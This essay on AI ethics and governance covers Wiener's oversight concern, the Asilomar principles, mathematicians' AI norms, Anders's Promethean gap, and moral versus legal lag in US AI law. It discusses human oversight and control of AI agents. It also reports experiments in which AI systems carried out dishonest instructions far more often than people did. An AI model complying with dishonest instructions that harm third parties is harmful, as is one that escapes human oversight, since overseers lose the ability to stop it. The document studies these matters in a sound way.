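Less secrecy would also make it easier to learn how people use AI. Carmakers in 1908 had little idea where their customers drove. A company that hosts an AI model can record what people ask it from the first day, so it could discover that many users were talking to the model for six hours a night long before researchers could learn this from a survey. If regulators or independent researchers could study such records while protecting users' privacy, they would depend less on prediction, though they would still have to work out how that much use affects people.

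### What would count as success

Tests so far have mostly graded AI on questions that people had already thought of. A better test would begin on the day a company releases a new product. An AI system and a panel of human experts would each list specific social effects they expect, with a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether each effect had happened. An independent party would keep both lists sealed.

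Suppose researchers agree three years later that the product caused ten serious harms. Suppose also that the experts had named only two of them, while the AI system had given high probabilities to seven and to twenty other harms that never happened. Officials could have used the system's list. A list of 10,000 effects that included all ten harms would be no use to them. The warnings would also have to come early enough for a legislature to act.

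One good result might be luck, so researchers would have to repeat the test on several products, including some whose harms surprised almost everyone. If AI systems kept finding those harms in time, and experts working without AI did not, the information problem in the Collingridge dilemma would have become less severe.

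## Did ethical norms for AI come before the technology?

Ogburn's hypothesis that norms usually adapt after technology changes had one exception, for adaptations that people prepare in advance. AI looks like a good candidate for this exception, because people were discussing how to control intelligent machines decades before anyone could build one that held a conversation.

### What people wrote early

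Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, keeps a list of AI principles and their dates. It begins with the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots in 1942.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about real machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, reports that Wiener had been lecturing on the ethics of computers since soon after the Second World War. By 1960 he worried mainly about speed, because a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and human criticism then comes too late to matter. In his example, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. The owner may be bankrupt, with a huge stock he can't sell, before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier.

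Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with what the machines can do. If they use a machine that they can't interrupt in time, they "had better be quite sure" that it has the purpose they really want. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction. His conclusion didn't depend on one, because he assumed only that the machines were faster than the people in charge of them.

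The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held for AI researchers in California that January. Each principle needed the agreement of 90 per cent of the researchers, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. Two of the 23 that passed are that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm.

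Many similar lists followed. Three years before ChatGPT came out, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies, professional bodies and others. They found transparency in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84.

However, 88 per cent of these documents date from after 2016. By then companies and public bodies were already using machine learning to sort job applicants and score borrowers. Many of the guidelines address the discrimination that such software can cause, so although they were early for chatbots, they came after some of the technology they cover.

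### Policy vacuums

The American philosopher James Moor gave the opposite account in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Computers let people do new things, and often either no policy covers the new conduct or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. Stealing a computer doesn't create one, because everybody already knows what theft is.

Moor thought a policy vacuum often came with a conceptual vacuum. Even legislators who agreed that inventors and writers deserve protection had to decide what a computer program was before they could protect one. If it was the expression of an idea, copyright traditionally protected it. If it was a process, it might need a patent, and if it was only an idea, perhaps nobody could own it.

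He also expected computers to change the questions people asked. At first people asked how efficiently computers counted votes. But in the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. People then asked what a fair election was, and whether some people should know the result before they voted.

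Moor's account is compatible with the early warnings, because a policy vacuum can exist even when everyone accepts the underlying principle. He later wanted ethicists to start work while a technology was still emerging. David Sanford Horner doubted that anyone could fill policy vacuums by anticipating them, partly because information about the future is so poor.

### Three tests

A norm should count as having come first in a useful sense only if somebody stated it before the AI capability it governs existed, it fits the systems people actually built, and it changes what people do.

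The timing test is easy to pass, since anyone can write a rule for a machine that doesn't exist. Asimov's laws pass it but do badly on fit, as Asimov knew, since many of his plots depend on the laws going wrong. The conduct test is the hardest to apply, because people might have behaved the same way without the norm.

Selection bias also affects these examples. Writers quote Wiener because he turned out to be right about something important, and they forget the early rules for machines that nobody built. The two norms below are therefore likely to do better than a typical early norm.

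### Human oversight

Wiener's rule was that people should understand a machine well enough, and soon enough, to stop it. This rule only partly came before the technology. A small version of the problem already existed, since he described machines that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. But he was writing more than sixty years before companies sold AI agents that could work on a computer for hours without help.

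The rule fits those agents very well. An agent can change hundreds of files while its user is away, and the user may need more time to understand the changes than the agent took to make them.

The rule has much less effect on conduct. Programmers who use AI agents can usually approve each action in advance. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention, but they had moved from checking every step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice the problems in time.

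These users fully comply with the Asilomar principle on human control because they chose to delegate. The principle is so broad that someone can follow it while giving up the kind of oversight Wiener wanted.

The EU AI Act is more specific. It requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also calls for those people to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These rules could change conduct, but European legislators have postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, almost eleven years after Asilomar.

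Even detailed rules may fail if people are bad at the tasks the rules assign them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them.

### Transparency

One of the two transparency principles on the Asilomar list, on AI in the courts, came after the technology. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider software's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although the company that made the software kept its method secret. Six months later the Asilomar researchers agreed that such a system should give an explanation that a competent person could check.

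The other principle, which they called failure transparency, is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. It came before the design behind most large language models, which Google researchers published that June. But researchers already knew that neural networks were hard to explain, and the principle responded to that weakness.

The principle identified a real problem, but developers do not yet know how to meet the standard it set. When a car's brakes fail, an engineer can often find the broken part. A company can record everything a language model read and wrote before it gave someone dangerous advice, but nobody can yet fully explain why the model gave it.

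Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected within weeks that the two Asilomar principles on transparency were "much too narrow". He expected many actions of advanced AI to be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. If a chatbot nudged millions of users slightly towards one political party, they might not notice, so nobody would ask for an explanation. Hibbard wanted developers to be open about what their systems were for and how they worked, whether or not anyone had reported harm.

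Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines calling for transparency differed on what to disclose. Some specified source code, others the use of data, the limitations of a system or the money invested in it. A company could publish its model's limitations, keep its training data secret and say it had followed the principle.

A group led by Stanford researchers has been scoring AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers made the questions harder for 2025, so the fall exaggerates any change in behaviour. Still, eight years after Asilomar, the average company disclosed well under half of what the researchers asked for, and was least open about matters such as training data.

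Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, explained in 2019 why this might happen. AI developers had borrowed the form of their principles from medical ethics, but doctors also have a shared aim, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI development had little of this. Jobin and colleagues found a similar gap between principles and practice, and noted that it was unclear who should enforce the guidelines. California legislators endorsed the Asilomar principles by reciting them in a resolution (ETO AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2023), but such a resolution places no duties on companies.

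### Credit for proofs

Mathematicians wrote their norms for AI as it was becoming good at their work. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* and published it on 2 June. They asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, and keep credit for humans. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

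Other scientists had already named ChatGPT as an author on several papers when the journal *Nature* ruled in January 2023 that a language model could not be an author. The usual reason, set out in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026), is that an author must be able to answer for the work and AI systems can't be morally responsible for anything.

Technical progress soon made part of the Leiden text outdated. Its drafters described AI as it stood in May, warned of plausible arguments that might be wrong, and advised governments not to believe the hype. In September, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists wrote that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners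 of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that one of the biggest had been solved a week earlier. The medallists had discussed their text for only about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely.

"A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" argued that the purpose of mathematics was understanding, and that solving problems was only a proxy for it. Mathematicians had seldom needed to insist on this, because a person who solved a famous problem usually understood the solution and could teach it to others. AI can supply a proof that no human has yet understood. The question then changes in the way Moor described, from how well a computer does a job to what the job is for. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value lies in understanding, but argued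 that what counts as understanding has always changed and will change again.

Disclosure seems to have spread quickly. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) spent a week in September checking every new paper in two fields for a statement about AI, and contacted some authors about their duty to report their methods. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. That figure doesn't show how many of the other papers used AI without disclosing it. It also doesn't show how much of the change was due to the declaration, since many journals already had their own rules.

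Authors also need to know what to disclose. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require details of how AI was used. He names the model he used for his own essay and says that it helped him find examples and legal precedents, recall words and prepare the bibliography, but that he wrote all the text himself. Readers learn much more from this than from a statement that AI was used.

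The norm on credit has been less successful. According to Quanta, OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Neither company needs a journal's approval to put a paper online. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, found no consensus on credit or disclosure in late October. Torres also described a project in which mathematicians volunteer to add missing citations and clarify proofs in OpenAI's papers, work that Alper and colleagues had assigned to a paper's authors.

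### Nudification apps

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The first to become widely known, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days after a public outcry, though copies kept circulating. The ability was new, but people already thought it wrong to make or share sexual pictures of someone without consent, and they applied that view at once.

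The AI Act of 2024 did not ban such apps. It required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is fake, which does little to help someone whose classmates are sharing one. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. European legislators then added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The European Commission's first draft, from November 2025, had not included one.

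The ban, which also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, has applied since 2 December 2026. It is too new to judge by its effects, and it can't remove copies of image models that people have already downloaded. But legislators needed only about a year after the scandal to put a rule in force, having failed to use the more than six years before it when they could have acted.

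### What separates the early norms from the late ones

| Norm | General idea | Relevant ability | Specific rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should be able to oversee and stop AI systems | By 1960 | Scoring software by the 2010s, capable agents by about 2025 | December 2027 (EU, listed high-risk uses) |
| It should be possible to find out why a system caused harm | By 2017 | Software with secret or unexplained methods by the 2010s | December 2027 (EU, automatic records for the same uses) |
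| Nobody should make sexual images of people without consent | Before AI | 2019 | December 2026 (EU) |
| Credit and responsibility for proofs belong to people | Before AI, though rarely stated | 2025–26 | Journals' own rules, no common one |

In each case, people had the general idea before the ability existed, or at least before its most powerful form did. The late norms look late because we date them from a specific rule or declaration, and the early ones from the first general statement. If we dated human oversight from its first binding European rule, it would be the latest of the four.

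The norms also differ in how easily people can turn them into rules. Legislators could describe a nudification app in a sentence, its victims could recognise themselves in the pictures, and few respectable businesses depended on selling such apps. Human oversight is harder to turn into a rule. It costs a company money whenever an employee stops to check something, its benefit is usually that it prevents an accident, and nobody can easily tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. The same amendment banned nudification apps and postponed the oversight duties, so the legislators' speed can't explain the difference.

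The way people agree on early norms probably makes them vaguer. If 90 per cent of participants must accept a principle, its drafters have a reason to leave out anything divisive, such as who pays and who decides. Participants at Asilomar also agreed that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. By February 2026 Anthropic was citing less careful competitors as a reason to drop its commitment to pause.

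AI therefore doesn't fit Ogburn's exception very well, because he meant an adaptation that people had worked out and were ready to apply. Wiener and the Asilomar researchers had only stated aims. Most of the lag came later, while people worked out what those aims required and who had to comply.

It is less unusual than it sounds for ethical norms to come before a technology. The idea that someone who causes an injury should pay for it is much older than factories, yet American legislators took decades to turn it into a system that paid injured workers. Ogburn measured his lag to the arrival of the laws and ignored how long people had held the idea behind them. AI follows his pattern if its lag is also measured to the arrival of laws.

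Stating the aims early still seems to have helped. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines that put human oversight first among seven requirements, and the AI Act's drafters drew on them two years later. Without the guidelines, they would have had to argue about the aims as well as the details. The Asilomar researchers agreed in 2017 that AI systems able to improve themselves must be under strict safety and control measures. But in 2026, when its models were already speeding up its research, Anthropic was still changing its definition of when its own measures should apply.

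## Can human moral imagination keep up with technical power?

Wiener and the Asilomar researchers could say in advance what they wanted from intelligent machines. The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought people also had to picture and feel what their machines did, and he doubted that humans could. Anders fled the Nazis in 1933, spent fourteen years in the United States and later campaigned against nuclear weapons from Vienna. His main book appeared in German in 1956 and in English in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*.

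### The Promethean gap

Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and their ability to imagine or feel its effects. He took the name from Prometheus, the Titan who gave humans fire. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists four versions of the gap from Anders's 1956 book: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body.

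In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay from the 1950s, Anders put rough numbers on the idea. He wrote that people can at best repent of killing one person and can perhaps imagine killing ten, but "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever". Because imagination and remorse normally hold people back, he concluded that larger deeds meet with less restraint.

*Theses for the Atomic Age*, which Anders wrote after teaching a seminar in Berlin in 1959, introduces the term "supraliminal" for a stimulus too large to produce a reaction, just as a subliminal one is too small. (Psychologists normally use the word for any stimulus strong enough to notice, which is nearly the opposite.) Even an effect that people know about can be supraliminal. A bomber crew, for example, may know the population of the city below them to the nearest thousand and still feel nothing in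 proportion to it.

"Promethean shame" is different from being unable to imagine what technology does. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* describes this shame as the inferiority people feel beside their own products, which are faster, more precise and easier to improve. A translator who feels clumsy next to a translation program has this shame, though she can easily picture what the program does. A general who orders an air raid may feel no such shame and still be unable to take in the deaths.

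### Why it is not a cultural lag

The gap Anders describes resembles a cultural lag. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, quotes him as saying that it widens "day by day", and Dawsey notes that he compared it to Marx's idea of culture trailing behind the economy. Ogburn's lags could end, as the one in American accident law did once the states had passed compensation laws, but in Anders's account the part that trails is a capacity of the human mind, which no statute can enlarge. Even in a society with settled moral views about mass killing and good laws against it, people would be unable to imagine 100,000 deaths.

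Anders also thought the nuclear danger would never end. Even if every bomb were destroyed, people would still know how to build them, so each generation would have to keep deciding not to.

Anders did not think the limits of the mind were completely fixed. He told his readers to widen their "moral fantasy", meaning their ability to imagine and feel what they do, and to have the courage to be afraid. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) calls this fear rational and action-guiding, and Anders wrote that it should drive people into the streets, not under the bed. But he admitted that the effort might make no progress, and held that repeated failure was no reason to stop trying. His advice is hard to test because no result would count against it.

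Dawsey objects from the left that blaming a failing common to all humanity hides the conflict between those who profit from a technology and those who don't. Anders partly anticipated this. *Theses* quotes a passage in which he calls it absurd and even dangerous to say that "we" made the bomb, because most people had no part in it and the phrase gives an alibi to those who did. Still, his theory explains why a decision-maker might feel too little, but does much less to explain why a company or a government wanted the product.

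### Jonas and the use of fear

Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders since they studied together in the 1920s, developed similar ideas into a theory of duty. According to Grelz, he once wrote to Anders to apologise for following Anders's arguments so closely. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas asks people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Older ethics mostly dealt with neighbours and the near future, where people could see what their acts did. Because technology now has effects beyond that range, Jonas thought people had a duty to work out those effects and a further duty to let themselves be moved by them.

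Hans Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". People often learn what they value only when they imagine losing it, so he wanted them to study the bad possibilities first. He also held that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to a gloomy forecast than to a hopeful one.

This rule works if only one of the options could end in disaster, but it gives no answer if both could. Jonas might tell a government to give up a dangerous technology, but the government may be just as afraid of a rival state developing it alone. Even with smaller stakes, fear can mislead. Reactor accidents frightened people far more than coal smoke did, although coal smoke has killed far more people.

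### Unfit for the future?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu draw a more radical conclusion, which they defend most fully in *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

1. Human moral dispositions evolved when people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only those nearby, in the near future.
2. People therefore care most about family and acquaintances, care little about the distant future, feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and do not feel much more for a thousand victims than for ten.
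3. Technology now lets people affect strangers all over the world and generations not yet born. It is also easier to harm than to help, since one person can kill many at once but can rarely save as many. Small groups may become able to cause "ultimate harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.
4. Democracies won't reliably correct for this, because voters and politicians have the same dispositions. Persson and Savulescu's main example is climate change.
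5. Moral education has improved people, but too slowly for the powers they are acquiring.

They conclude that scientists should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, to be used alongside education. They do not claim that any such treatment exists.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The fourth and fifth are weaker, because they are predictions about what institutions and education can do. Experiments can test part of the second, and psychologists have tested the claim about numbers many times.

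### Birds and children

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, or 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest.

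The study has weaknesses. Exxon paid for it and, facing huge claims after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. The questionnaire also described all three numbers as small percentages of the bird population, from far below 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so people may reasonably have thought that the difference hardly mattered. The economist Richard Carson reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that most surveys that varied the size of a benefit did get higher offers for more of it. Desvousges and two colleagues replied in 2012 that a detectable rise can still be much too small, as it would be if someone offered to pay $80 for 2,000 birds and only $100 for 200,000.

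Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that compassion fades as numbers grow. In a 2007 experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of the story.

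This result has not held up well. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) found that a single identified victim attracts more help than a statistical one, but the correlation was only about 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect.

The evidence that people respond weakly to scale is much stronger than the evidence that one child's story has special power. But it supports a milder claim than Anders's, which is that concern grows with the number of victims, but much more slowly than the number itself. People also respond more to numbers when they can compare them. Someone who sees only one version of the bird question has little idea whether 20,000 is a lot, but hardly anyone who saw all three would choose to save the 2,000. These studies also measure willingness to help, while Anders was mostly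 concerned with what stops people from doing harm.

### Objections to moral enhancement

The British philosopher John Harris objects that the moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu propose would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that doing right deserves no credit without that freedom. They reply that a person made more sympathetic still chooses, just as a naturally kind person does, and that preventing a catastrophe could justify some loss of freedom. Their first reply seems right about mild enhancement, but much less so about anything strong enough to stop a determined mass murderer.

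There is also no drug that does what Persson and Savulescu want. The hormone oxytocin looked promising because early studies linked it to trust. But Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 and 2011 that it made Dutch men favour their own group, one of the biases Persson and Savulescu want to reduce. Later research on oxytocin has given mixed results, so neither finding is reliable.

The treatment would also have to reach the most dangerous people, who are the least likely to volunteer. If one person can cause ultimate harm, enhancing 99 per cent of the population still leaves millions who could do it. Governments could make treatment compulsory, but the officials in charge would have the same defects as everyone else, a problem Persson and Savulescu acknowledge.

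Making people more altruistic may not make them more sensitive to the number of victims. If a drug doubled someone's concern for every victim, she would care twice as much about both ten deaths and a million, but the million would still count for far too little compared with the ten.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who have written on moral progress, dispute the policy conclusions drawn from claims about human evolution. People abolished slavery with the same evolved minds as those who had kept slaves. Buchanan and Powell think concern for strangers depends heavily on circumstances such as physical security and good institutions, which people can change without drugs.

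### Acting well without picturing the whole

The best reply to Anders is that people don't need to imagine a huge harm to prevent it. Nobody who negotiated the treaty on CFCs could picture every skin cancer it would prevent. They needed estimates, a list of chemicals and a schedule for ending production.

Statistics let people weigh deaths in proportion to their number, which feelings alone don't do. The US Department of Transportation gives every death that a safety rule would prevent the same value, more than $13 million in recent guidance. An official who uses that figure will count 200 deaths as a hundred times worse than two, whatever she feels about them. Prohibitions spare people the calculation. A soldier who has learned never to use poison gas doesn't have to estimate how many people it would kill.

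Anders knew a version of this reply. According to Grelz, Anders complained that the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who also wrote about the bomb, had moved responsibility from persons to institutions. Anders argued in *Commandments* that the division of labour keeps people from being afraid. Citizens leave the bomb to politicians and generals and assume they no longer have to worry about it, but the politicians and generals can't imagine its effects any better than anyone else.

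He was right that institutions can dull responsibility as well as organise it. A ministry can use the same arithmetic to plan a bombing campaign or a vaccination campaign. Someone also has to decide which harms to count, and that may depend on whether anyone cares about them.

The evidence on taboos is mixed. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo. But when Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about an imaginary war with Iran, about six in ten approved of a nuclear strike on a city to spare 20,000 American soldiers. Approval was about the same whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million, much as Anders would have predicted. If the taboo works, it may mainly restrain leaders and officers, and fear of retaliation may explain some of the restraint that people attribute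 to it.

Timing is a bigger problem for the institutional reply. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. They did better with lasers designed to blind people, which they banned in 1995, before armies had used them widely. It helped campaigners for that ban that anyone can picture going blind. Institutions can manage harms that nobody can imagine, but they may not get started until a harm has already happened or people can imagine one.

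### Giving orders to AI

Several writers have applied Anders's ideas to AI. Schwarz (2019), in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, argues that people must exercise their moral imagination or their capacity for responsibility will waste away. In a later interview with Christopher Hobson, she called the distance between AI and moral imagination a "steep abyss". Political Theology Network quotes Anders on computing machines that "assume responsibility while humans stand by". These are interpretations, and none measures whether responsibility has declined.

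Experiments on delegation offer some evidence. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a task, such as reporting the result of a die roll, in which they could earn more by lying. Some reported the result themselves and others instructed a machine to do it. According to Disabled World's summary of the 13 studies, which had more than 8,000 participants, 95 per cent were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making more money. The study's preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested cheating more often when they could bring it about without telling the machine what to do.

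These experiments don't test the Promethean gap as Anders mainly described it, because a false report of a die roll is easy to imagine. They show that people object less to wrongdoing when they don't have to spell it out or carry it out. Anders had noticed this too. He wrote that people now often act by triggering effects they never see, but he thought the size of the effects mattered more. An AI system can combine large effects with distance from the act. A manager might tell it to cut the cost of insurance claims by a tenth, and it might wrongly reject 10,000 of them. She never decided to reject any particular claim, and 10,000 is too many for her to feel much about.

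Before AI, she would have needed a large staff to do this. Each clerk would have handled a few claims at a time, so none would have had to imagine 10,000 victims, and some might have objected, leaked the policy or quietly paid a widow what she was owed. Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although people did not always ask machines for more cheating. Delegating to AI can therefore weaken the moral reactions of the person giving the instructions and remove those of the people who would have carried them out. If the work takes minutes, nobody has much time to object.

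Human subordinates were never a reliable safeguard. In an open letter to the son of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, Anders argued that such crimes needed a great many people to go along with them. A principal who uses AI instead of people avoids the chance that some of them will refuse.

An insurer could restore part of that check by requiring the manager to read fifty randomly chosen rejected claims before the system sends out the rest. Fifty is few enough to read properly, and if five were wrong, that would suggest about 1,000 errors in every 10,000 rejections. The manager would read individual cases and use statistics to estimate the total, so nobody would have to imagine it.

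Developers can also train AI systems to refuse. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. A developer can give every copy of a model the same rule, while an employer cannot give all its staff the same conscience. But the developer decides what the model will refuse, and a powerful customer may press for fewer limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

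## Is moral or legal lag the tighter limit on governing advanced AI?

Institutions can restrain people who cannot imagine the harm they might do, but only if those institutions have rules to apply. A rule for AI may be missing because people have no settled moral view of the new situation. This is moral lag, and faster legislatures would do little to fix it. A rule may also be missing because of legal lag, where people have a settled view but nobody has turned it into law. In that case, more ethical debate would do little to help.

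### A test

A constraint is binding if removing it would change the outcome while the other constraints stay in place. A bakery with flour for 100 loaves and oven space for 60 will bake 60. The oven is the binding constraint, because more flour won't help. If the bakery has flour for only 60 loaves, it needs both more flour and a bigger oven to bake more, and neither helps by itself.

Moral lag is the limit on governing AI if legislators could act but nobody has a settled view of what they should do. If most people already agree on a norm and no law follows, further agreement would probably make no difference, so moral lag is not the limit.

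Deciding what counts as agreement is the hard part, because people may agree on an aim but on none of the details a law requires. Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, but a statute has to specify who tests a model, what they test for, and what happens if it fails.

### What Americans want done about dangerous models

The United States is a good place to apply the test to the most capable AI models, because many of their developers are there and pollsters have often asked Americans about AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey that made people choose between safety rules and speed. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center) and YouGov (2026) give the answers to simpler questions from early 2026. Two more polls followed that autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow,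 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports one by the University of Southern California.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, speed 9%, unsure 11% |
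| Pew, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Should there be more regulation of AI, less, or the same amount as now? | Much more 48%, somewhat more 27%, the same 9%, less 4%, not sure 11% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, right pace about 25%, too slowly 8% |
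| University of Southern California, October 2026 | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | Too little 76% |

The agreement crosses party lines. In the October survey, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought the government was doing too little, as did 73 per cent of people who use AI every day. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. The group has a reason to want that result, but it is consistent with the other findings.

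People agree less as the questions get more specific. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep or how much slower they would let AI develop, and someone who would accept a delay of three months might refuse one of five years. In the same survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, but only 48 per cent wanted the government to do it. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31 per cent were in favour, 40 per cent were against and 30 per cent weren't sure.

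A policy can get much more support in polls than in a vote. For years, for example, more than 80 per cent of Americans have told pollsters that they support background checks on all gun sales. But in 2016 Maine voters rejected a measure to extend the checks to most private sales, and Nevada voters passed a similar one with barely more than half the vote.

Even so, most Americans seem to agree that the government should impose some safety rules on AI developers. About eight in ten also say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

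### Three bills and no law

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on the most capable AI models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

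The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill. It contains no binding federal safety standards.

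Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grew, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

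If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 1, 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. In their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive before then, in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

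### Why hasn't agreement produced a law?

Many AI bills never come to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

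President Trump has also spoken against regulation. On 19 November, the day the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His administration has been stricter than that statement suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, and the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But a president can drop such demands more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

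By the test, legal lag is the tighter limit here. If the share of Americans who want more regulation rose from 76 per cent to 90, the bills would probably still be waiting for a vote. But a president and congressional leaders who wanted a law could probably get one with public opinion as it is. The term "legal lag" doesn't explain why the law is missing, though, and there are several possible reasons.

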